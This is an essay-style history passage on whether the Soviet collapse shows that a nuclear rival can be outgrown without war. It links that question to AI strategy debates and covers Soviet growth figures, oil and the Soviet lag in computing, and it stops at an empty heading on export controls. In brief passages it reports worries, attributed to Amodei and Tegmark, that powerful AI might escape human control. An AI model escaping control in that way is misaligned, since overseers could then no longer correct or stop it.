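# The Soviet collapse as a precedent for prevailing over a nuclear rival without war

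## The claim that a nuclear rival can be outgrown, and the events it rests on

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 while it still held thousands of nuclear warheads, and the Cold War ended without the war that it and the United States had prepared for since the 1940s. Historians still disagree about why. The question has recently gained practical importance because some writers on artificial intelligence treat the Soviet collapse as a precedent. They reason that if AI makes the American economy grow much faster than China's, China might collapse too, without anyone having to risk a nuclear war.

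The strongest version of the claim is that nuclear weapons stop an enemy from invading but cannot make an economy grow, keep allies loyal, or keep a country's own officials believing in its system. On this view, a state can be safe from attack and still lose a rivalry if the other side pulls far enough ahead.

A country outgrows a rival through a growth lead, a lasting advantage in the rate of economic growth. Even a small lead compounds. If one economy grows at 5 per cent a year and its rival at 2 per cent, the faster one doubles in relative size in about 24 years and quadruples in about 48. Suppose the two started level and each spent 5 per cent of its output on its armed forces, a share economists call the defence burden. To keep matching its rival's spending, the slower country would have to devote 10 per cent of output to the military after 24 years and 20 per cent after 48. Eventually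 it would have to sacrifice living standards or give up the competition.

This arithmetic is incomplete, though, because a nuclear state does not have to match its rival. It needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a fairly small arsenal may be enough if it is hard to find. A government that wants only to be safe can do very little as the gap widens. The claim therefore also requires either that the rival's leaders want things that require more spending than safety does, such as allies, prestige or a following abroad, or that its people and officials compare their lives with life elsewhere and lose faith.

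### Kennan's forecast

George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, published the idea before the Soviet Union had a nuclear bomb. *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), which appeared in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947 under the pseudonym "X", recommended "containment", meaning patient, long-term resistance to Soviet expansion wherever it appeared. Kennan predicted that the strain would promote tendencies leading to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

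Most of Kennan's reasons concerned the Soviet Union's own condition. The war and forced industrialisation had exhausted the population. Heavy industry had run far ahead of farming, housing and roads. Supreme power had changed hands only once, from Lenin to Stalin, and that transfer had taken twelve years to consolidate and killed millions of people. His most specific warning was that the Communist Party had tolerated no other organisation, so if disunity ever paralysed the Party, he thought the country might change "overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest".

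The West's part in this was to apply pressure and set an example. Soviet doctrine held that capitalism was in decay, and an America that visibly coped with its own problems would make that doctrine look foolish. Kennan thought there would be deep repercussions among Communists even if an expected American depression failed to arrive. This is the closest he came to the claim that a nuclear rival can be outgrown, but he called it an exaggeration to say that American behaviour "unassisted and alone" could bring Soviet power down early. He also warned against threats and bluster, since a government that fears for its prestige may be unable to yield even when it wants to.

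American Foreign Relations' *Containment* describes the policy as a promise of American victory in the long run without preventive war. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, Kennan meant mainly economic and political pressure, but his idea resulted in military containment. If containment worked, it is therefore unclear which version was responsible.

Kennan's forecast is weaker evidence about nuclear rivals than its fame suggests, because the Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until August 1949, two years after his article appeared. Its timing was also loose, since Kennan asked what ten to fifteen years of containment would do and the Soviet state lasted another forty-four. A prediction that covers both "breakup" and "mellowing" is also hard to get wrong. The passage about the Party is better evidence of foresight, but it describes a weakness in Soviet institutions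 that another rival may not share.

### Amodei's entente and the "eternal 1991"

The AI version of the claim owes most to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mainly about the good that AI might do, also sets out an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of the benefits to countries that backed it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

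Amodei wrote that this could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991", a world where democracies have the upper hand. He was alluding to Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued that liberal democracy had outlasted its ideological competitors. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* notes that Fukuyama's article on this came out before the Berlin Wall fell. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* interprets Amodei as describing an AI boom that might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

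Amodei claimed less than the slogan suggests. An adversary that accepts his bargain stops competing, but it keeps its borders and quite possibly its government. He also hoped that information censors could not block would bring political change inside autocracies, though he expected that change to be gradual. Military superiority is half of his plan, so the claim that a growth lead would be enough by itself goes further than he did.

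The claim depends on the lead lasting. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft, works against that. RAND, an American policy research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the opposite case, in which an economic lead compounds until a rival can no longer catch up. Amodei has taken diffusion seriously. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, might have joined the few firms able to train the largest models. He called this a milestone and thought it made export controls on chips more important.

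In 2026 Amodei still argued for the coalition and the lead, but his emphasis shifted towards defence. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is largely about danger. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summed up its advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, another of his essays called for democracies to share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, and compared a country with AI facing one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

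A larger change came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and might escape human control. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still opposed any slowdown that would let Beijing take the lead, and that he backed limits on sales of advanced chips to China. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. This approach looks more like the arms control of the 1970s than the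 Soviet collapse of 1991.

It is doubtful that China would agree to both halves. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Kennan had made much the same point about Moscow and prestige.

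### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, attacked the entente strategy in the month it appeared. He objected to the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. If he is right, the strategy harms American security whatever one thinks of China.

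If Tegmark is right about control, the entente fails regardless of the Soviet precedent. Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to his view, at least on the danger of going too fast. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection to the September essay, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

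But Tegmark's objection is about the danger of getting the lead, so it does not affect the historical claim. Even if the AI stayed under control, or the growth came from tools well short of AGI, which Tegmark himself would like to see built, it would remain an open question whether a rival would give way. The answer depends on what a superior economy can do to a state that nobody dares to invade.

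### What a nuclear state can still lose

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib divide the future according to whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. If AGI let one country disable another's arsenal, that country could dictate terms under threat of annihilation. They are unsure that this is feasible, because warheads are simple devices, submarines hide in a very large ocean, and sea water limits even excellent sensors. A frightened government could also spread launch authority more widely or rig its missiles to fire automatically, at a greater risk of accidental war. In any case, 1991 is no precedent for a world in which deterrence fails, since nobody disarmed the Soviet Union before it collapsed.

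If deterrence instead holds, a nuclear threat is credible only when the stakes are high enough to justify the risk of retaliation. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. A country with AGI could therefore win proxy wars and push its rival out of contested regions, but it could not safely invade the rival's homeland. In Goldstein and Salib's example, the rival is the United States, which would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. If the rival were China, it would likewise lose influence abroad but keep its own territory.

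I think Goldstein and Salib's argument is right about what outsiders can take by force. But besides its influence abroad, the Soviet Union lost about a quarter of its territory and nearly half its population when its own republics left, without a foreign army crossing the border. Deterrence can't stop a country's own republics from leaving, so the argument can rule out conquest without ruling out collapse.

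It also matters what one means by prevailing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers how China might react if the United States alone developed superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if either the Communist Party has been ousted or the country is no longer a great power. A China that ousted the Party but kept its factories, its missiles and its claim to Taiwan would meet this definition, and so would a China that was still under the Party but no longer a great power. An American strategist might be content with only one of these outcomes.

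Delaney's essay also casts doubt on the "no shot fired" part of the claim. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to be disempowered in this way at about 70 per cent. If it did, Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. These are one researcher's guesses, but the worry behind them is reasonable, because a government that expects to be defeated has a motive to act first.

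### Four outcomes, 1985 to 1991

The phrase "the Soviet collapse" covers four separate outcomes: the retreat from the rivalry with the West, the loss of Eastern Europe, the end of Communist Party rule, and the break-up of the state.

In 1985 the Soviet Union had a command economy, in which the state sets output targets, prices and investment in place of markets. Much of the argument about its decline concerns total factor productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital. The Communist Party was the only legal party. The country consisted of fifteen union republics, national units such as Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania, each with its own government and a formal right to secede that none had been free to use.

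Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Party leader in March 1985, set out to repair this system. Perestroika aimed to restructure the economy and political system, while glasnost relaxed censorship and opened public debate. The Conversation's *The End of History* holds that such reforms both delayed and brought on the collapse.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes General Secretary of the Communist Party | Starting point |
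| December 1987 | Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan sign a treaty to scrap intermediate-range land-based missiles | Retreat from the rivalry |
| December 1988 | Gorbachev tells the United Nations that he will cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops | Retreat from the rivalry |
| February 1989 | The last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan | Retreat from the rivalry |
| June to December 1989 | Communist rule gives way across Eastern Europe; the Berlin Wall opens in November | Loss of Eastern Europe |
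| March 1990 | The Soviet parliament ends the Party's constitutional monopoly on power | End of Party rule |
| March 1990 | Lithuania declares independence | Break-up of the state |
| July 1991 | The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, dissolves | Loss of Eastern Europe |
| August 1991 | After a failed coup, Gorbachev resigns as Party leader and parliament suspends the Party | End of Party rule |
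| December 1991 | Ukraine votes for independence; the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare the Union at an end; Gorbachev resigns | Break-up of the state |

The order of events matters for the AI argument. Gorbachev was already cutting forces and signing treaties while the Party ruled unchallenged and all fifteen republics remained in the union. By the end of 1989 the West had most of what it wanted from the Cold War, and the Soviet state lasted two more years. If prevailing means that the rival stops competing, the United States had largely prevailed before the break-up. The break-up added little to that victory and raised concern about who would control the warheads.

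A cause of one outcome need not be a cause of the others. The cost of the arms race might explain why Gorbachev wanted treaties without explaining why Ukrainians voted to leave the Soviet Union. The outcomes did affect one another, since people in Vilnius could see what had happened in Warsaw. But that influence worked through Soviet politics, and a lead in economic growth counts as a cause of the later event only if it set off the earlier one.

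For each episode, one has to ask whether Western superiority caused it and, if so, whether through military spending, technology, trade, or the example of a richer society. It also matters whether the episode would have happened under other leaders or institutions. In March 1985, for example, the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, could have chosen a more orthodox leader than Gorbachev.

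## Slowing Soviet growth, 1960 to 1985

In the late 1950s the Soviet economy appeared to be growing faster than America's. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned Congress in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 per cent a year, the gap between the two economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970. In a presidential debate the next year, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 per cent of America's and said he did not want to see it reach 60 per cent or more. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, predicted that Soviet output per head would pass America's by around 1970.

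The lead soon disappeared. According to *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's collection of essays on its Soviet analysis, the agency reported that Soviet output had grown by only 2.5 per cent in 1963, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief West European governments. Bad harvests accounted for much of that year's slowdown, but growth never returned to the pace of the late 1950s.

### How fast the economy grew

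*Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg 2014) collects the CIA's successive estimates of Soviet growth. The table compares the last of these, from 1990, with the official Soviet figures and those of Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who distrusted the official figures and recalculated growth largely from physical quantities.

| Average growth, per cent a year | CIA | Khanin | Official Soviet figures |
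|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1966–70 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 1971–75 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 1976–80 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 1981–85 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Growth slows sharply after 1970 in all three series, but they differ on how close to zero it had fallen by 1985, partly because they measure different things. The CIA estimated gross national product, which includes services, while Khanin and the official statisticians used the Soviet concept of national income, which leaves most services out.

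The official figures are the least reliable. Managers reported output to the ministries that judged them by it, so they had good reason to exaggerate. They could also charge more for a product by presenting it as new or improved, and statisticians then counted part of the price rise as growth.

Adding up tractors, coal and haircuts is also difficult because the total depends on which country's prices are used. Countries tend to produce more of whatever is cheap at home, so Soviet output looks larger at American prices than at Soviet ones. The CIA averaged the two. Yuri Dikhanov, an economist at the World Bank, argued that the choice of method can affect a comparison considerably more than errors in the underlying data.

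Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a famous critic of the CIA's estimates, said the agency had put the Soviet economy at about three times its real size. Trachtenberg thinks the estimates were probably too high, but by much less than that, because so small an economy could not have built the Soviet armed forces. In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), Angus Maddison, a leading authority on historical national accounts, found considerable merit in the agency's work, particularly on growth rates.

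If the CIA's estimates were roughly right, the West barely outgrew the Soviet Union before 1985. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), the published version of Trachtenberg's article, gives the agency's estimates of Soviet output as a percentage of American output. The ratio rose from about 48 per cent in 1961 to 51 per cent in 1969. A later series, calculated somewhat differently, puts it at 58 per cent in 1975 and 55 per cent in the early 1980s. At that rate of decline, the ratio would have taken about a century to halve.

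On Khanin's figures the American growth lead after 1975 was larger, perhaps two or three percentage points a year, but by 1985 it had lasted only a decade. The West had a higher level of output throughout. By the CIA's calculations, the United States and its allies produced about three times as much as the Warsaw Pact in 1960, and the ratio was about the same in 1970 and 1980. The Soviet Union had stopped catching up with a much richer rival, but it never faced anything like the growth lead that some people expect from AI.

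### Why adding capital stopped working

The Soviet economy grew mainly by adding machines, buildings and workers. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks this worked very well at first (*The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, 2001). In 1928 the country had little capital and many peasants with too little to do, so new factories could hire them with almost no loss of farm output. From 1928 to 1970 Soviet output per head grew faster than that of any other country with a similar starting income except Japan.

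By the 1970s nearly everyone had a job. The share of first-shift factory jobs that were vacant rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 4.9 per cent in 1970 and 12.2 per cent in 1985. A research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported in the 1970s that 10 to 12 per cent of new capital was unused because there was nobody to operate it.

The state could also invest only so much, as the Harvard economist Abram Bergson explained in the 1960s. To keep capital growing faster than output, investment must take an ever larger share of output, which leaves less for consumers and the army. As the capital stock ages, more of that investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. By the CIA's estimates, investment rose from about 23 per cent of output in the late 1950s to about 27 per cent in 1969, but growth did not pick up. Bergson concluded that the Soviet Union would have to rely on productivity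 instead.

Extra capital loses its value faster when it is harder to substitute for labour. Economists measure the ease of substitution by the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its capital per worker by 1 per cent when the elasticity is 1, and by 0.4 per cent when it is 0.4. At an elasticity of zero, each machine needs a fixed crew, so a second machine adds no output without a second crew.

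Consider an economy with capital K and labour L in which

output = [0.5 K^(−1.5) + 0.5 L^(−1.5)]^(−2/3).

The elasticity of substitution here is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The usual alternative is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. With equal shares for capital and labour, its output is the square root of the product of K and L. In the table, labour stays at 1 while capital doubles repeatedly.

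| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.4 | Gain from doubling | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1.30 | 30% | 1.41 | 41% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 13% | 2.00 | 41% |
| 8 | 1.54 | 5% | 2.83 | 41% |

In the first economy, output can never pass 1.59, however much capital the planners add. In the second, output has no ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as much capital as the one before.

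Depending on which of these functions is used, the same growth figures can imply that Soviet technology was getting worse or that it was improving while the country ran out of workers. On the growth rates that Allen uses, which run slightly above the CIA's final estimates, capital grew about sixfold between 1960 and 1985, labour grew by about two-fifths, and output rose to two and a half times its 1960 level. The Cobb-Douglas function says that the extra capital and labour alone should have raised output 2.9-fold, so productivity must have fallen by about 0.6 per cent a year. The function with an elasticity of 0.4 predicts only a 2.1-fold rise, so productivity must have grown by about 0.7 per cent a year. Both calculations set capital, labour and output to 1 in 1960 and give capital and labour equal weights. The weights are only for illustration, but the problem is general.

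### Easterly and Fischer's explanation

Martin Weitzman, an American economist, proposed the second reading in 1970, when he estimated a Soviet elasticity of about 0.4. The best-known later test is Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995). It first compares growth across countries from 1960 to 1989, adjusting for investment and human capital (the education and skills of a country's people). After this adjustment, Soviet growth was the worst in the world, and its relative performance deteriorated over time. Many countries grew more slowly in absolute terms, but the Soviet Union got unusually little growth for its high investment.

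A production function fitted to Soviet data for 1950 to 1987 again gave an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 0.4. Productivity growth stayed roughly constant, so the falling return on capital accounted for the slowdown. Japan and South Korea had also raised their capital faster than their output, so heavy investment alone could not be the problem. In market economies the elasticity was about 1 or higher, and investment continued to raise output.

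Their result is weaker than it once looked. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple estimation error and showed that correcting it changed the results substantially. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that the elasticity rises from 0.37 to 0.75, with a much larger margin of error, and that productivity growth now declines. At 0.75, the three doublings in the example above would raise output by 39, 33 and 28 per cent, much closer to Cobb-Douglas than to the original finding.

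In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but wrote that a modified version of their model still shows a low elasticity. An earlier study, *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (1990), also found an elasticity that was below 1 and falling quickly. So diminishing returns probably contributed to the slowdown, but the estimates are too unstable to show that they explain nearly all of it.

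If productivity growth did decline, the traditional explanation is that Soviet firms had little reason to innovate. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, which they could miss if they interrupted production to introduce a new product or process. Research institutes worked separately from the factories that were supposed to use their inventions. The country also had trouble borrowing ideas because it relied mostly on publications. Joseph Berliner, a specialist on Soviet industry, pointed out in 1973 that technology also spreads through products and people, and that people are the most effective channel.

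These habits were old, however, and Soviet institutions changed little around 1970, so the habits cannot easily explain a sudden decline unless something else changed too. The same weaknesses may have done more damage once the easy gains were gone. Vladimir Popov's *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* reports that productivity growth peaked at 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s and then fell in every decade until it turned negative in the 1980s, which looks more like gradual exhaustion than a sudden break.

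### Allen's case against the planners

Allen blames the slowdown on bad investment. He can reproduce Soviet output per head in 1989 to within 10 per cent by putting Weitzman's low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour into a simple growth model, but he does not believe the elasticity was that low. Economists estimate it by assuming that producers choose the cheapest mix of the two, which Soviet producers did not do. If planners waste capital on a large scale, the data will show capital rising quickly and output hardly at all, and a statistician will mistake the waste for a technical limit.

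His main comparison is with Japan. In 1950 output per head was $1,873 in Japan and $2,834 in the Soviet Union. Both countries invested heavily, and by 1989 investment had reached 38 per cent of output in Japan and 35 per cent in the Soviet Union. By then output per head was $17,757 in Japan and $7,078 in the Soviet Union.

Allen's best evidence comes from individual industries. Soviet electricity output rose 2.3 times between 1965 and 1975 while the industry's capital rose 2.1 times, a good return. In iron and steel, capital grew by 55 per cent between 1975 and 1985, employment by 9 per cent and output by only 10 per cent. He attributes the difference partly to a decision to modernise old works instead of building new ones. In 1970 about 60 per cent of investment in iron and steel went on re-equipping and expanding existing plants, compared with 20 per cent in electricity. Gosplan's studies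 found that adding capacity at an old steelworks cost 55 per cent more than adding it on a new site. Modernisation did not save labour either, as plants in Russia that received such investment in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 per cent.

The leadership's other big mistake was to insist on self-sufficiency as mines and oilfields in the European part of the country ran down, and to develop Siberia's at enormous cost. Between 1975 and 1985 the coal industry increased its capital by 62 per cent and its workforce by a quarter, but produced only 4 per cent more coal. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28 to 39 per cent. Japan, by contrast, had almost no minerals and bought them wherever they were cheapest. The Soviet Union could also have used less energy, but most farms, homes and factories lacked meters, and firms whose losses the state covered had little reason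 to care about the price.

Allen adds one external cause, the arms race, which drew scientists and engineers away from civilian industry. He attributes the rest of the slowdown to mistakes by Soviet leaders.

Allen's account explains the differences between industries better than a single national elasticity does, but it does not show that wiser leaders could easily have fixed the problems. Steel managers hoarded workers because they expected higher targets, and planners had no reliable way to tell how many workers a rebuilt plant needed. Market economies also build bad steelworks, but the losses usually force someone to stop. Allen thinks the greatest virtue of markets may be that no single person has to solve every new problem. The particular mistakes may have been avoidable, but a command economy made them unusually expensive and hard to correct.

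Neither account attributes Soviet stagnation to Western growth, which matters for the AI argument. The Soviet Union would have run short of workers and cheap ore even if the American economy had not grown.

### Oil and grain

High oil prices softened the slowdown in the 1970s. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who directed Russia's market reforms in 1992, centred his explanation of the collapse on the later fall in oil prices. Soviet farms could not feed the growing cities, so the government bought grain abroad and paid for it largely with oil revenue. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop limiting production to support the oil price. Within a year the price had fallen by more than half. Gaidar estimated that this cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year. The government could have cut food imports, military industry or its support for Eastern Europe, but each cut was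 politically dangerous, so it borrowed.

Barnes had noticed that colleagues often cited oil in conversation, but when he reviewed the English-language scholarship for *Do We Have a Winner?* (2011), he found that few of the major studies gave it much weight. He objects that the economy was still generally providing for its citizens after oil revenue fell, and that a leader could have tried many stopgaps. He also notes that the three leaders before Gorbachev had each responded differently to economic trouble.

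These objections are strongest against the claim that cheap oil forced Gorbachev to reform. He became leader in March 1985, six months before the Saudi announcement, and already believed that the economy needed changing. The objections are weaker against Gaidar's point about money. A government that must import food has less time to experiment when its income drops, and reforms it might have survived in 1975 could have become much riskier by 1987. Cheap oil plausibly explains why the later crisis was so severe, but it cannot explain why the leadership chose the reforms it did.

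Even if Gaidar is entirely right, his argument gives little support to the claim that a country can prevail over a nuclear rival by outgrowing it, because the decisive event would be a Saudi decision. Some writers credit President Reagan with arranging that decision, but Barnes points out that the Saudis themselves wanted to punish other members of the oil cartel for overproducing. America's greater wealth did not cause the oil shock, though the shock did expose a real weakness, since a better-run Soviet economy would have depended less on oil.

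### From slow growth to collapse

Western economists noticed the Soviet economy's problems early. In 1962 Gregory Grossman of Berkeley argued that the command economy was increasingly at odds with the needs of a modern society. Three analysts wrote in 1966 that any major changes might come quickly and affect all of Soviet life. In the late 1970s the CIA predicted that growth could fall to about 2 per cent a year. Many academic specialists thought this forecast too gloomy, but it turned out to be nearly correct.

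Others were more impressed by Soviet investment. Paul Samuelson, whose economics textbook was the best-selling of the period, long expected Soviet output to catch up with that of the United States. *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* recounts the economist Brad DeLong's defense of such forecasts as a reasonable use of the standard growth model. That model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which adding capital can raise output without limit.

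Hardly any of these people predicted that the state would disappear, and in 1985 they had little reason to. The economy was still growing, by 1.8 per cent a year on the CIA's figures and 0.6 per cent on Khanin's. The government could pay its debts and borrow from Western banks. Moynihan came closer than most with his 1979 article "Will Russia Blow Up?", though he was badly wrong about the CIA, which had been reporting the slowdown for fifteen years.

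Stagnation explains why so many Soviet officials wanted reform. The Party had justified decades of sacrifice by promising prosperity, and it had come to judge its own success by rapid growth. In 1966 Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy, saw that running the economy by command could not cure the slowdown, but that the Party could hardly give up either its commands or its promise. The West's higher living standards mattered because they gave people something to compare that promise with.

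The slowdown had already lasted twenty years when Gorbachev took office. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, complained of widespread economic problems in 1970 and responded by tightening control. Since stagnation was compatible with both that policy and perestroika, it cannot explain why reform came in the late 1980s or why it took the form it did.

The slowdown explains even less about the break-up. Barnes points out that many governments have survived much worse economic trouble, including the Bolsheviks after 1917 and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Russia's economy shrank drastically in the 1990s, and officials and managers stole state property on a huge scale, yet the Russian Federation held together.

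## The Soviet lag in computing

The closest Soviet parallel to an AI lead is the American lead in computing, a general-purpose technology that both armies and banks needed. American companies improved it quickly for decades. The Soviet Union had able computer scientists and spent heavily on research, but it fell behind and never caught up.

### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframes, the large shared computers that did most data processing at the time. The models differed in speed and price but ran the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger one without rewriting its software. Soviet computers came from separate institutes and mostly could not run each other's programs. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, an online history of Soviet computing, large enterprises were by then installing automated control systems and needed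 common standards, and IBM's machines showed that a fully compatible family was possible.

It is unclear exactly when Moscow decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier. The official history dated it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European allies agreed to build the machines together. But Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, recalls that engineers were already working in 1967 and 1968 on three models with speeds of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second, which factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow later built.

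This became the ES series, from the Russian for "Unified System", also known as Ryad. Copying was attractive because IBM had already solved the hard design problems and its customers had written a huge stock of programs. But the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memorandum from the 1970s, judged the project to be at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production still several years away. The first ES machines reached customers around 1972, about seven years after IBM's originals and a year after IBM had begun shipping their successors.

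Copying IBM's computers perpetuated the Soviet lag. Soviet engineers could not start until IBM had a machine on sale. They then had to obtain one, work out its logic, redesign it around Soviet components and equip factories to build it, while IBM worked on the next model. Engineers could also learn little from a finished computer about how to mass-produce reliable chips and disk drives, where Soviet industry was weakest. Once Soviet offices depended on IBM-compatible programs, each new ES machine had to follow IBM's design decisions. In 1972, for example, IBM made virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer physically has, standard across its range. ES machines got it towards the end of the decade.

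The gap in computing power can also grow while the lag in years stays constant. Suppose the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every three years. A country seven years behind gets about a fifth as much for its money. Ten years later the ratio is the same, but both countries get ten times as much computing power for that sum, so the difference between them is ten times larger.

Several leading Soviet designers opposed the decision. Some preferred a partnership with the British manufacturer ICL, whose engineers could have taught them things they couldn't learn by studying a machine. Still, the realistic alternative may have been a collection of incompatible Soviet designs with very little software. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, called the series backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic importance. The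 Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of the machines. Copying probably gave Soviet offices more usable computers than they would otherwise have had, but the country could not get ahead by copying.

### The gap by the mid-1980s

Western estimates of the lag in the 1980s ranged from about five to fifteen years, depending on the type of machine. The gap in numbers was widest for personal computers. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 of them and the United States made 8,668,000, or 170 times as many, according to *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000). Mainframes in ministries suited a command economy well enough, but personal computers with printers were a problem for the Party, which kept photocopiers locked up to control copying.

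The Soviet Union spent a growing share of its income on research in the early 1980s, but this did not help much. The number of foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11 per cent between 1981 and 1985.

### Why managers avoided new technology

Soviet managers had to meet output targets that had the force of law. The Wilson Quarterly's *Muddling Through* points out that the officials in Moscow who set these targets were not the ones who had to meet them. Under this system, a manager might refuse better equipment even when it was free.

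Suppose a Soviet factory makes 100 machines a month and has a yearly target of 1,200. New equipment would raise its output by a fifth, but installing it would stop production for three months. The factory would make only 1,080 machines that year, so the manager would miss the target and lose the bonus. A private owner might accept the lost output because the factory would make 1,440 machines in every later year. But the Soviet manager could expect planners to raise the target to about 1,440, so the bonus would be no easier to earn than before.

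Accurate electronic records might also have exposed the spare workers and materials that managers hoarded, so it was safer for them to use computers for payroll.

### Glushkov's network

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran a computing institute in Kiev, wanted to connect Soviet factories to the planners. His project, known by its Russian initials, OGAS, would have had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities and as many as 20,000 in enterprises. Factories would have reported output and stocks as they changed, and planners could have adjusted the plan with current figures instead of waiting for paper returns. In the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the historian Ben Peters describes OGAS as a real-time, decentralised but hierarchical network for all the information in the command economy.

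In the late 1950s Anatoly Kitov, an army computing specialist, proposed that civilian planners share the army's computers, and lost his post. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, treats Kitov's plan as the forerunner of Glushkov's, which officials discussed from 1962 to 1970 and then partly rejected.

Rivalry between agencies was the main obstacle to the network. Whoever ran it would have controlled information that every ministry's power depended on. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan competed for control of it, and the industrial ministries did not want outsiders looking at their accounts. At a Politburo meeting in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition, and the leadership approved only separate systems for individual ministries and enterprises. Each ministry then developed its own, and most of these systems could not exchange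 data. In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) traces how agencies debated and revised the proposals.

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters blames the Soviet failure to build a national computer network on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. He contrasts this with the United States, where the state paid for the research network that grew into the internet and researchers cooperated.

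OGAS might have failed anyway. It needed thousands of reliable computers, which the ES programme was slow to deliver, and sending managers' reports faster would not have made them honest. But the United States did nothing to stop it. In 1962 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that Soviet cybernetics could give Moscow a tremendous advantage by 1970.

### Export controls and the Farewell case

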